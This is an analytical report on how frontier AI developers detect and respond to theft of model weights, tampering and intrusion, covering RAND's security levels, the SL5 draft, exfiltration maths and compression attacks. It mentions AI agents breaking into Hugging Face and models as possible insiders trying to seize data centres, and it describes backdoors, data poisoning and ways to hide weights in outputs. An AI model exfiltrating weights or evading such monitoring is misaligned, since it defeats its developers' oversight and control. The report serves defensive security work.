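# Detecting and responding to the compromise of frontier AI systems: the security capability required

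## What can be stolen or altered, and what detection and response involve

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models in large data centres and sell access to them over the internet. A frontier model is compromised when an unauthorised person or program can read, copy, change or control the model or the machines around it. Incident response is the work of analysing the compromise, containing it, removing the intruder and restoring the company's systems. This work can begin only once someone has detected the compromise.

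### The weights and the systems around them

A frontier AI model is a very large calculation, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation. Training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's answers. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run or modify the model.

Companies with closed models do not usually publish file sizes, but some competitors release their weights, which allows a comparison. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded 2.8 trillion parameters in a download of 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the same model would fill about 5.6 terabytes. Either version fits on one large hard drive, but is big enough to stand out in the traffic of a closely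 monitored network. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of weight theft that drew on interviews with 32 experts, counted this size as an advantage for the defender.

Someone who steals a model's weights pays only to run the model, which costs far less than training it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a trained model.

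Copies of the weights sit in many places. The training cluster saves a version at intervals, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Every group of inference servers, which answer customers' requests, has to load the weights into memory. Researchers keep copies to experiment on, and backups add more. Some copies leave the developer's premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), for example, announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI from states, noted that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops. RAND wanted companies to gather the copies onto a few monitored systems, a step that much other monitoring requires. It asked for this as early as the second of its five security levels, which range from withstanding amateurs to withstanding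 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Intruders usually start with credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) rather than the weights, because credentials let them pass for legitimate users. In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's xAI left a key in a public code repository. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Its holder could query those models, but nothing in the report suggests that the key allowed copying them.

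Build systems, which turn source code into running programs, and package servers, which distribute software components, matter because other machines accept their output as safe. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes a recent example. An attacker obtained a key that the coding company Cursor had issued to a supplier, used it to copy stored data, and found further credentials in that data. The attacker then placed a doctored copy of an Anthropic programming tool on Cursor's extension marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. Data pipelines, which collect and prepare the text a model learns from, need the same scrutiny because anyone who can edit the training data can influence the model without direct access to its weights.

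Companies also guard their research methods, whose theft is much harder to detect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that such knowledge is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can leave with a training technique memorized, which would be impossible with a terabyte of data.

### Theft, tampering and control

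Theft of weights means exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation's systems without permission. In October 2026 an intruder used internal credentials at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that for a limited set of accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". Those were customers' unfinished models, far less valuable than a frontier developer's flagship, but the kind of loss is the same. An attacker can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is a borderline form of theft, and monitoring the weight files would not detect it because the weights never move.

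Tampering changes a model or the process that produces it. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who, it alleged, had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued, alleging deliberate sabotage through manipulation of code (Insurance Journal, 2024). The case illustrates insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, alters or leaks what they can reach. People notice crude sabotage because it makes training fail. A subtler attacker might plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, in a model that otherwise works normally.

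An intruder who controls infrastructure can run programs on the company's machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in a second incident, on 24 October, someone entered through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload. Often the motive is only free computing. Greig also reports that Google's investigators found that intruders who hijack access to AI models have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. The same foothold on a frontier developer's training cluster would be worth much more, because it would put both theft and tampering within reach. The intruder could also be an AI. Thiergart wants companies to treat their own models as a new type of insider that might try to seize a data centre, and in July 2026 OpenAI's test agents broke into another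 company, Hugging Face.

### The response cycle

Response begins long before any incident, with the collection of telemetry, which is the logs and measurements that machines, networks and accounts produce about their own activity. Security engineers decide what to record, how long to keep it and how to stop an intruder from erasing it. For weights, the useful records are fairly simple, such as which account opened the files, from which machine, and how much data then left the protected environment (the egress traffic). A lawyers' guide, Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), warns that ordinary logs are not much help when an AI system has produced no reliable forensic records. The warning is fair for tampering but goes too far for theft, because ordinary logs can capture the copying of a terabyte-scale file if logging was switched on.

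An alert is a signal that something in the telemetry looks wrong. Detection engineers write the rules that trigger alerts, such as one that flags a storage server that never contacts the outside world when it starts sending data there. Alerts also come from people outside the organization. Some searches start without an alert. In a compromise assessment, specialists called threat hunters look for signs of an intruder that alerts may have missed.

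Triage follows, in which an analyst on shift decides whether the alert is a false alarm, how serious it is if not, and whom to notify. This step fails easily. In the xAI case, the security firm GitGuardian warned the employee about the exposed key on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The team told it to file a report through the company's bug-bounty programme, and someone removed the repository a few hours later. Detection had worked, but for two months the warning apparently stayed with someone whose job did not include acting on it.

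If triage does not rule out the alert, an incident responder opens an investigation and calls on two kinds of specialist. A digital forensics analyst reconstructs what happened on a system from traces in logs, memory, disks and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's hardware). The analyst might start by copying a suspect server's memory before anyone restarts it, since a restart erases the memory. The analyst then lines up records from many machines by time. These records might show that an account logged in from an unfamiliar address, opened a directory four minutes later, and then started a large transfer. Much of the work is accounting for gaps in the records, reconciling clocks that disagree and checking for innocent explanations. The result is a timeline that notes how strongly the evidence supports each entry.

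A reverse engineer works out what a program or device does from its compiled code or hardware, without its source. The engineer loads a file the intruder left behind into a tool that translates machine code into readable instructions, then traces them function by function. The engineer may also run the file on an isolated machine and watch what it tries to contact. The analysis should show what the program can do, where it sends information, and what distinctive marks the company can search for on every other machine. Running the file is often not enough. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, described the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates. That code stayed inactive for about two weeks before it contacted its controllers, so an analyst who ran it for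 an afternoon would probably have seen nothing, but could have found the delay by reading the code. Nevo added that the firmware of AI chips usually goes unaudited, so an AI company may need to reverse engineer lower levels of the machine than most businesses do.

For tampering, the Legal 500 guide recommends pairing forensic staff with people who know machine learning, because investigators must work out what someone altered and how the alteration spread through what the model learned. Tampering leaves statistical traces, but they are hard to tell from ordinary drift in the model's behaviour.

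Containment cuts off the intruder's ability to do further harm while the investigation continues. An incident commander makes the decision to contain, and network and identity engineers carry it out by isolating machines and revoking credentials. Acting early alerts the intruder, perhaps before investigators have found every way in. In espionage cases that can be a reason to wait, but it is a weak one when model weights are being stolen, because the intruder may keep copying them in the meantime.

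Eviction means removing every foothold, so that the intruder cannot return by the same means. The same engineers do most of this work, using a list from the forensics analysts and reverse engineers. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Fireworks revoked and replaced affected credentials and service accounts in bulk, removed excess privileges, closed the route the attacker could use to create new credentials, isolated infected systems and preserved logs as forensic evidence. Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, helped. However, a company can only evict intruders from its own systems. Fireworks was the supplier in the Cursor case, and the doctored tool appeared on 29 October, five days after Fireworks had caught its second intrusion.

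Recovery returns the systems to normal use. Infrastructure engineers rebuild machines from trusted copies, machine-learning engineers check the models, and monitoring staff watch for the intruder's return. Fireworks moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment and temporarily disabled customers' self-service dataset transfers.

These steps overlap, and early findings are provisional. Fireworks said in its first notice that it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that notice alongside a later update, in which the company had found unauthorised access to both. Such statements reflect how far an investigation has got, so one issued in the first week deserves little weight.

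### What a defender can and cannot undo

A company can't cancel stolen weights as it can a stolen password, because weights are only data and run on the thief's own machines without any contact with the developer. Nevo pointed out that monitoring customers' requests then no longer matters, and that the thief can train away the model's guardrails. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

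If a stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its maker releases a better one. The prospect of a better model within months therefore matters much less for misuse than for competition between countries. When Rodriguez suggested to Nevo that stolen weights soon become outdated, Nevo granted that this matters for such competition, though even there a theft could save the thief years.

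Detection is most useful before the copying is complete. The time available depends on the size of the files and the speed of the outgoing connection, and an interrupted transfer may leave the intruder with a file that will not run as the original did. If the alert comes after the copying is complete, the company cannot get the model back, but it can still close the route before it trains its next model, warn the government, and check whether the intruder changed anything.

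Tampering is easier to recover from than theft if the company can tell which version of the model is clean, because it can then replace the altered one. The usual tool is an integrity check, which tests whether a file or system still matches a trusted earlier state. It works well when someone has altered finished weights in storage, but badly when the damage entered during training, because the file then matches records of a model that was already bad. The Legal 500 guide notes that someone may have poisoned the training data weeks or months before the model behaves oddly. Every version saved since then is suspect, and if investigators cannot date the tampering, they cannot tell how far back to go. Thiergart warns that even covert sabotage, which is very hard to detect and may take effect only gradually at first, can cause enough underperformance and wasted resources to leave a developer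 substantially behind.

### The evidence, and the cases missing from it

Several kinds of evidence help show what a company needs to do all this. Experts have drawn up frameworks of what they would require. Engineers have calculated how long thefts take and run experiments on catching them. Victims and investigators publish case reports, and response firms publish statistics about their clients and the results of exercises. Job advertisements and staff records give some idea of whom AI companies employ, and government doctrine describes how states handle the same work.

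None of these includes a theft that stayed secret. Copying weights leaves the originals in place and working, so the owner learns of the theft only if someone finds a trace of it. Statistics on dwell time, the time between an intruder's first entry and its discovery, also leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. According to Nevo, the SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, so a survey of the victims during that period would have recorded no intrusion.

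Expert interviews fill part of the gap. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND concluded that counting detected operations would systematically understate the danger. But someone had detected those attacks and kept them quiet, and officials with clearances know no more than anyone else about attacks that nobody detected. RAND also wrote that most state-grade intruders persist for years before discovery, though the work it cites is, judging by its title, a study of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. How long a flaw stays secret is related to how long an intruder stays hidden, but the two are different measurements.

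The published record probably makes defenders look more capable than they are, because it leaves out any thefts they failed to detect. The size of this bias is unknown. A company with no recorded theft of model weights may have had none, or may have lacked the telemetry to detect one.

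## What expert frameworks say a security team must be able to do

The public record of AI thefts is too limited to show which skills a defender needs, so the most detailed answers come from the judgement of security specialists. The fullest collection of their judgements is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight who worked in security. The rest were government security specialists, leading figures from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The researchers kept a method on the list if they found a real case of its use, if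 most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

They then sorted attackers into five grades by people, time and money. The third grade includes both criminal groups and insiders, who have fewer resources but already have access, because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The fourth covers the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations those states care about most. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a company needs against the matching grade of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it.

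To decide which measures belong at which level, experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed with each method against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 meant more than 80%. The researchers normally introduced a measure against a method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, though they adjusted the lists after further rounds with the experts. This rule treats a 15% chance of success as no threat, yet an attacker who made five independent attempts at those odds would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The measures at each level may therefore be too weak for a company that expects repeated attacks.

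### The skills at each level

The table gives the measures that bear on detection and response.

| Level | Attacker | Monitoring added | Response and staffing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with days and up to $1,000 | A log of which accounts opened the weights, and when | Basic incident response, possibly by one person |
| SL2 | One professional with weeks and up to $10,000 | Uneditable records of sensitive actions; searches for stray copies of the weights | A funded team on call day and night; reports of severe breaches to law enforcement |
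| SL3 | Ten professionals with months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Automated anomaly detection and manual sampling; compromise assessments; integrity checks; decoys | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger; one with experience of state-grade attackers; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year and up to $10 million | Logs that hardware protects from editing; alerts on any unfamiliar behaviour; continuous compromise assessment | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state-grade attackers; discovery of zero-days; rehearsed thefts |
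| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with state support, years and up to $1 billion | Frequent physical inspection of every device on the isolated network | A dedicated team that hunts for zero-days affecting the company's own systems |

At SL1, the person responsible for security must be able to contain and recover from a rudimentary breach, then read the logs and fix the flaw. That may be enough against amateurs who try many targets and move on. A professional can attack at night or during a holiday, so at SL2 a qualified employee or contractor must always be on call. The company must also set its procedures and budget in advance. Its records must be impossible to edit because a competent intruder will try to erase the evidence.

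Detecting insiders takes different skills, because they log in with valid accounts and a list of accounts that opened the weights looks normal. At SL3 the team watches for odd behaviour, such as unusually long connections, a jump in outgoing data or large amounts of model output that no human could read. It may also set up a decoy (a "honeypot"), such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, so that any access triggers an alert. RAND includes decoys even though many of its experts thought them ineffective.

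Colleagues may notice an insider before automated monitoring does. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only employees who were caught, so it may overstate how often colleagues notice. The finding is still a good reason to make reporting easy. The insider-threat programme at SL3 includes easy reporting, background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for staff with access to the weights.

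SL3 also introduces compromise assessment. At this level, RAND tells defenders to assume that some attackers have zero-days or unexpected access, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. Such attackers may never set off an alert. The team also runs frequent integrity checks on the software that guards the weights. At least one member must have experience defending against state-grade attackers or working as one, which gives them a better idea of where such intruders hide and how they behave once inside.

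A state intelligence service may take over the machines that keep the logs, so at SL4 logs travel through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, to a separate network where the intruder can't edit them. The team also stops relying on lists of known signs of attack and instead investigates any behaviour outside a small set it has defined and understands. This takes a lot of staff time, which is one reason devices at SL4 are also limited to the few functions they need.

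States also stockpile zero-days, so an SL4 team needs a significant number of people who can find such flaws in widely used software. These people can fix flaws before an attacker exploits them, and are more likely to recognise an attack that uses one.

The SL4 team must also test whether the weights can be stolen. Test software inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, while human testers start at the server that holds the weights and look for a way out. Many classified government networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet, run the automated kind of test. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. The figure comes from one unnamed person and covers an unspecified number of networks, so it can't be converted into a failure rate for a single data centre. But it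 suggests that even organisations with long experience of isolating networks need to keep checking that the isolation holds. A patient attacker can wait for a lapse, or cause one by disrupting a vital service so that staff hurriedly plug in a device to repair it.

SL5 mostly adds isolation. The weights stay either on a completely separate network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month, or inside tamperproof hardware that cannot output them. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and staff check devices for drill holes and swapped cables, perhaps weekly. The company maintains eight independent layers of defence, up from four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND adds no new logging or alerting measures at this level and does not enlarge the team, relying much more on prevention than on a faster response to stop the best attackers.

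The detailed lists do not name digital forensics or reverse engineering as a skill the team must have. The closest requirements are the log review at SL1, the audits of hardware source code at SL4, and the search for zero-days, which often involves reading compiled code. A company could meet the written SL4 requirements and still have nobody who can reconstruct an intrusion from a copy of a server's memory. One likely reason for the omission is that RAND's scope excluded any planning for what to do after a theft.

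For a company with more than 2,000 employees, the SL3 rule of five per cent requires over 100 people, which is more than the SL4 figure. SL4 includes everything in SL3, so the larger number applies, and SL4 adds experience rather than headcount. RAND does not explain how it arrived at two dozen, ten or 100, so these numbers are best read as rough indications of scale.

### The draft SL5 Standard

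The industry task force that Thiergart co-leads has begun to turn SL5 into requirements that engineers can build to. It wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March and supplements the catalogue of security controls kept by NIST, the US standards agency. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families.

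This first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It has no section on incident response or audit logs. For detection and response it mostly refers companies to NIST's existing controls, so a company that followed it in full would still have to design its own response team.

The draft's architecture also depends as little as possible on detecting theft. The weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long "even if attempts go undetected". The draft does not specify how low this limit should be. The company also measures how much data goes out, compares the traffic with its usual pattern and looks for information hidden inside innocent-looking files. It must test whether data can get out,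 at intervals it chooses, and keep tamper-evident logs of the checks that its chips are running authorised code.

Thiergart and colleagues go a little further than RAND on the analysis of attacks. A company must keep samples of hostile material it detects, such as poisoned training data, and study how they work. It must also record which version of its detector screened which data, so that it can screen the data again when the detector improves. The NIST text that accompanies this control gives reverse engineering as one way to analyse malicious code. The drafters concede, however, that effective methods for analysing material aimed at AI models are still a research topic.

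The staffing rules are much more developed. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels by its access to protected models and critical systems. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and for the top two levels the company also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An insider-threat programme brings together information security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources, and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

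Some of these rules would make incident response harder. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and there must always be two of them. An outside forensics firm like the one Fireworks called in would therefore need a constant escort, or employees whom the AI company had vetted in advance. Critical operations on the weights also need two authorised people, at least one from the highest level. If containment involves such an operation, an engineer working alone on the night shift can't carry it out. NIST warns organisations to consider the delay this can cause where public safety depends on an immediate response.

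Thiergart and colleagues expect that companies may need the government most for vetting. A private employer can search only the sources the law allows, so an adequate check may require classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legislation. The government could also help companies get stronger encryption devices and access to trusted chip suppliers. It remains unclear whether a company gains much real assurance by certifying its own secure facilities, and how closely it may monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

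### Secrets too small for a network alarm

Much of this monitoring works because model weights are big. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to research secrets, which they call algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to obtain these insights. Glimpsing a screen can be enough to obtain one, and a limit on outgoing data would not prevent or record that.

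The experts rated obtaining these secrets through people as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, even amateurs. But for weights, RAND's experts had given bribery and extortion the lowest feasibility score for the bottom two grades of attacker. The ratings differ partly because employees often share ideas without any pressure, at conferences or among friends.

Detection therefore shifts from network traffic towards people and documents. As the main protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, which limits each person and system to the part of the research they need. This should also help investigators, because if only six people knew the whole of a leaked technique, they can interview those six first. It also makes an employee who opens files from another project easier to notice. A company that wants to protect both insights and weights needs network specialists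 as well as people trained to handle insider cases.

### How reliable the frameworks are

These frameworks record what experts believe works. RAND did not compare the breaches suffered by companies at different levels, and it presents its lists as a rough guide rather than a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed on details of SL3 and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which matter most, so a company with too few staff to do everything at once has less guidance on what to do first.

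They agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing and the importance of modern, well-run basic infrastructure. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine while a program uses it. Good infrastructure lets a security team see what is happening and act on it. Building and running such infrastructure well is the study's best-supported advice for detection and response. A company without an accurate list of its machines and accounts will gain little from hiring specialists to search for unknown vulnerabilities.

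The biggest gap is tampering. RAND excluded the integrity of models from its scope and left poisoned training data off its list of attacks. The integrity checks at SL3 cover the software that protects the weights from theft, although RAND notes that companies could extend them. A company could therefore meet every item on the SL4 list without employing anyone who can tell whether its model contains a backdoor. Thiergart and colleagues make integrity a goal and require companies to isolate incoming data until it passes screening. But they acknowledge that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

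The attacker grades are also becoming outdated. They measure an operation in people and dollars, which made sense in 2024, but AI agents can now do part of an intruder's work, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. As a result, $10,000 probably buys a more capable attack than it did then. A company that chose its security level by the kind of attacker it expected may need a higher one.

### Can a private company reach SL5?

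In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some individual experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state.

The best argument that a company can succeed is that it can make the target very small. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer whose most valuable model mainly does AI research inside the company and so doesn't need an internet connection. The developer can keep the weights in a few guarded rooms and limit outgoing data so tightly that stealing them over the network would take too long to be useful. If the hardware sets that limit, even a thousand skilled attackers with a store of zero-days cannot exceed it. RAND also avoided measures that depend on novel research, so the remaining work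 is mostly engineering, though some of it is hard. It cites the secret keys on which secure websites ultimately depend as an encouraging precedent, because they are extremely sensitive yet support a service used across the internet.

The first objection is that a state can bribe employees, threaten their families or train an agent to apply for a job. RAND's experts gave each method their highest score for the most capable states, a better than 80% chance of success, but they assumed a victim with only SL1 defences. Good vetting is one of the main protections, but the SL5 drafters doubt that private vetting is sufficient. Their limit on network traffic also leaves a physical route open, because the company must move larger transfers on encrypted storage devices, which an employee recruited by a state might handle.

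Suitable hardware is not yet on sale either. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to protect their memory, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features. Governments have had clearances, counterintelligence services and secure buildings for decades, but RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches.

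The case against is stronger for a company acting alone, mainly because of the vetting problem. The narrower goal of preventing weight theft over a network looks more realistic, because a company can build hard limits on outgoing data itself, and these could make such theft very difficult. The limits would do little to stop a spy who memorises a training method or an insider who alters a model, so the company would still need people who can detect and investigate those attacks.

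## Detecting the theft of model weights: calculations and experiments

RAND and the SL5 standard both rely on the size of model weights to slow a thief. A calculation shows how much time that size gives a defender. Recent experiments test how much of this advantage remains when the thief shrinks the weights or hides them in ordinary traffic.

### From transfer time to response time

The time needed to copy a file out of a network is its size in bits divided by the outgoing rate in bits per second. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Copying them out takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, and 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit per second.

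A company can also calculate its limit on outgoing data from the time its responders need. If they need 30 days to notice a transfer, investigate it and cut it off, the outgoing rate must stay below about 3 megabits per second across all routes combined. Ten thousand servers, each allowed to send 1 megabit per second, could together send 10 gigabits per second, which is enough to copy out the whole model in 13 minutes.

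These rates require very different teams. If the company has only 2.2 hours to respond, whoever is on shift has to see the alert, judge it and have the authority to cut the connection, whereas 93 days is enough time to hire outside investigators.

Slowing the transfer helps only if someone is likely to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Over 93 days, a team with a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day would miss it 91% of the time, while a team with a 5% chance would miss it less than 1% of the time.

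The limit on outgoing data can't be too low if the model serves customers, because its answers to them count towards the limit too. For a service on the scale of GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That is 3 terabytes a day, or an average of 278 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that bandwidth would have the example model in eight hours. A very low limit therefore suits a model used mainly inside the company, which is the case the SL5 draft is meant for. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their hardware limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by combining results, before anything crosses the boundary.

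Compressing the answers would also allow a lower limit, because text generally compresses more easily than weights. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model with add-ons for each topic to compress chat text without loss to about a tenth of its size in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The receiving computer has to reproduce that model's calculations exactly, or the decoding can fail.

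In a more extreme experiment, Anthropic's large model Opus sent only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from the smaller Haiku. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but Opus could solve. But Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the ten bits from Opus often added little.

### Limits that companies have announced

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on the traffic leaving the environments that hold the weights, and systems that can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. These controls are among more than 100 aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder deep in its systems would find it very hard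 to steal the weights before being detected.

The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time Anthropic would have. According to the announcement, building the controls also forced the company to work out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its detection and response. That knowledge could be very useful even while the limits are loose, because an analyst who doesn't know the normal flows is unlikely to spot an abnormal one.

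OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a different control, which lets research workloads communicate with the outside only along approved paths. This stops a thief from sending weights to an arbitrary server, but does not in itself limit how much data goes to each approved destination. Babu (2025), in *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk*, reported that OpenAI was still relying on egress controls, along with access controls and monitoring.

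OpenAI tightened its security further while developing Astra, a model whose hacking ability it thought might be critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and additional monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because it had not yet moved them to environments that met the new requirements.

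### How far compression shortens the transfer

The calculation so far assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. Brown and colleagues asked what happens if the thief compresses them first. In their threat model, the intruder already controls a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder hides the data inside normal-looking responses to accounts that the intruder also controls. The time in days is then

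T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues use the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They assume that the thief has up to 200,000 accounts, that hidden data makes up at most 10% of the output, and that the weights can be compressed to 1/32 of their original size. At those upper limits, a service that produces only text would leak the full model in 6,000 days and the compressed one in 188 days. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and just under 4 days. With half an hour of speech per user, they fall to 6 days and less than 5 hours. They therefore suggest separating the servers that hold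 the weights from the ones that send images and sound to customers.

The calculation uses a 0.1% daily chance of detection, which is a guess. At that rate, compression raises the thief's chance of success on the text-only service from 0.2% to 83%. If the daily chance of detection were 2%, the same compressed theft would succeed only about 2% of the time. The quality of monitoring matters at least as much as compression here, and nobody has measured it for this kind of theft.

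Companies compress models to run them more cheaply and need the compressed version to stay fast, but a thief can accept a slow and expensive reconstruction. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with entries from small lookup tables, rebuilt the model from those tables and then trained it further to repair the damage. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to 1.15 bits per parameter and lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

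The paper describes this as 16-fold compression relative to 16-bit weights, though the ratio is closer to 14. The example model starts at 8 bits, so it shrinks only about sevenfold. The table also includes a less aggressive setting of 3.01 bits, which lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same test by 5 points.

| Copy of the one-trillion-parameter model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
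|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 3.01 bits per parameter | 376 gigabytes | 50 minutes | 35 days |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days |

Even under RAND's proposed SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, stealing the smallest copy would take only about three months, compared with 20 months for the full terabyte.

It is unclear whether a frontier model would still perform well after such compression. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per parameter, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they measured only how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals and did not test the model's answers. Some models also can't be shrunk as much because they are already compact.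 Kimi K3 uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 would make it about four times smaller. A security team should probably still plan for the 13 days, since planning for 93 and being wrong would be much worse.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences. The first was to train a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this increased the difficulty by only 3% to 10%. The second was to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that fragments stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers easily undid this for one layer of a model, although recovering the whole model looked much harder.

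The researchers preferred the third defence, a forensic watermark. The company hides a 128-bit message in the weights of each copy, recording where and when that copy existed. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and it was still readable after the model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens. If a stolen model turned up, the mark would show which server to examine first. It would not raise an alarm during the theft, and it is useless if the thief never lets anyone see the weights. The researchers also did not test it against deliberate removal, and 1.2 million tokens is little training compared with the billion they used to repair a compressed model.

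### Replaying responses to find hidden data

A company cannot close the channel that Brown and colleagues describe, because customers must receive answers. But it can check whether the answers are the ones its model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this, called inference verification.

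A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. With the same prompt, model and seed, a second run should pick nearly the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in a response has to change some of those choices.

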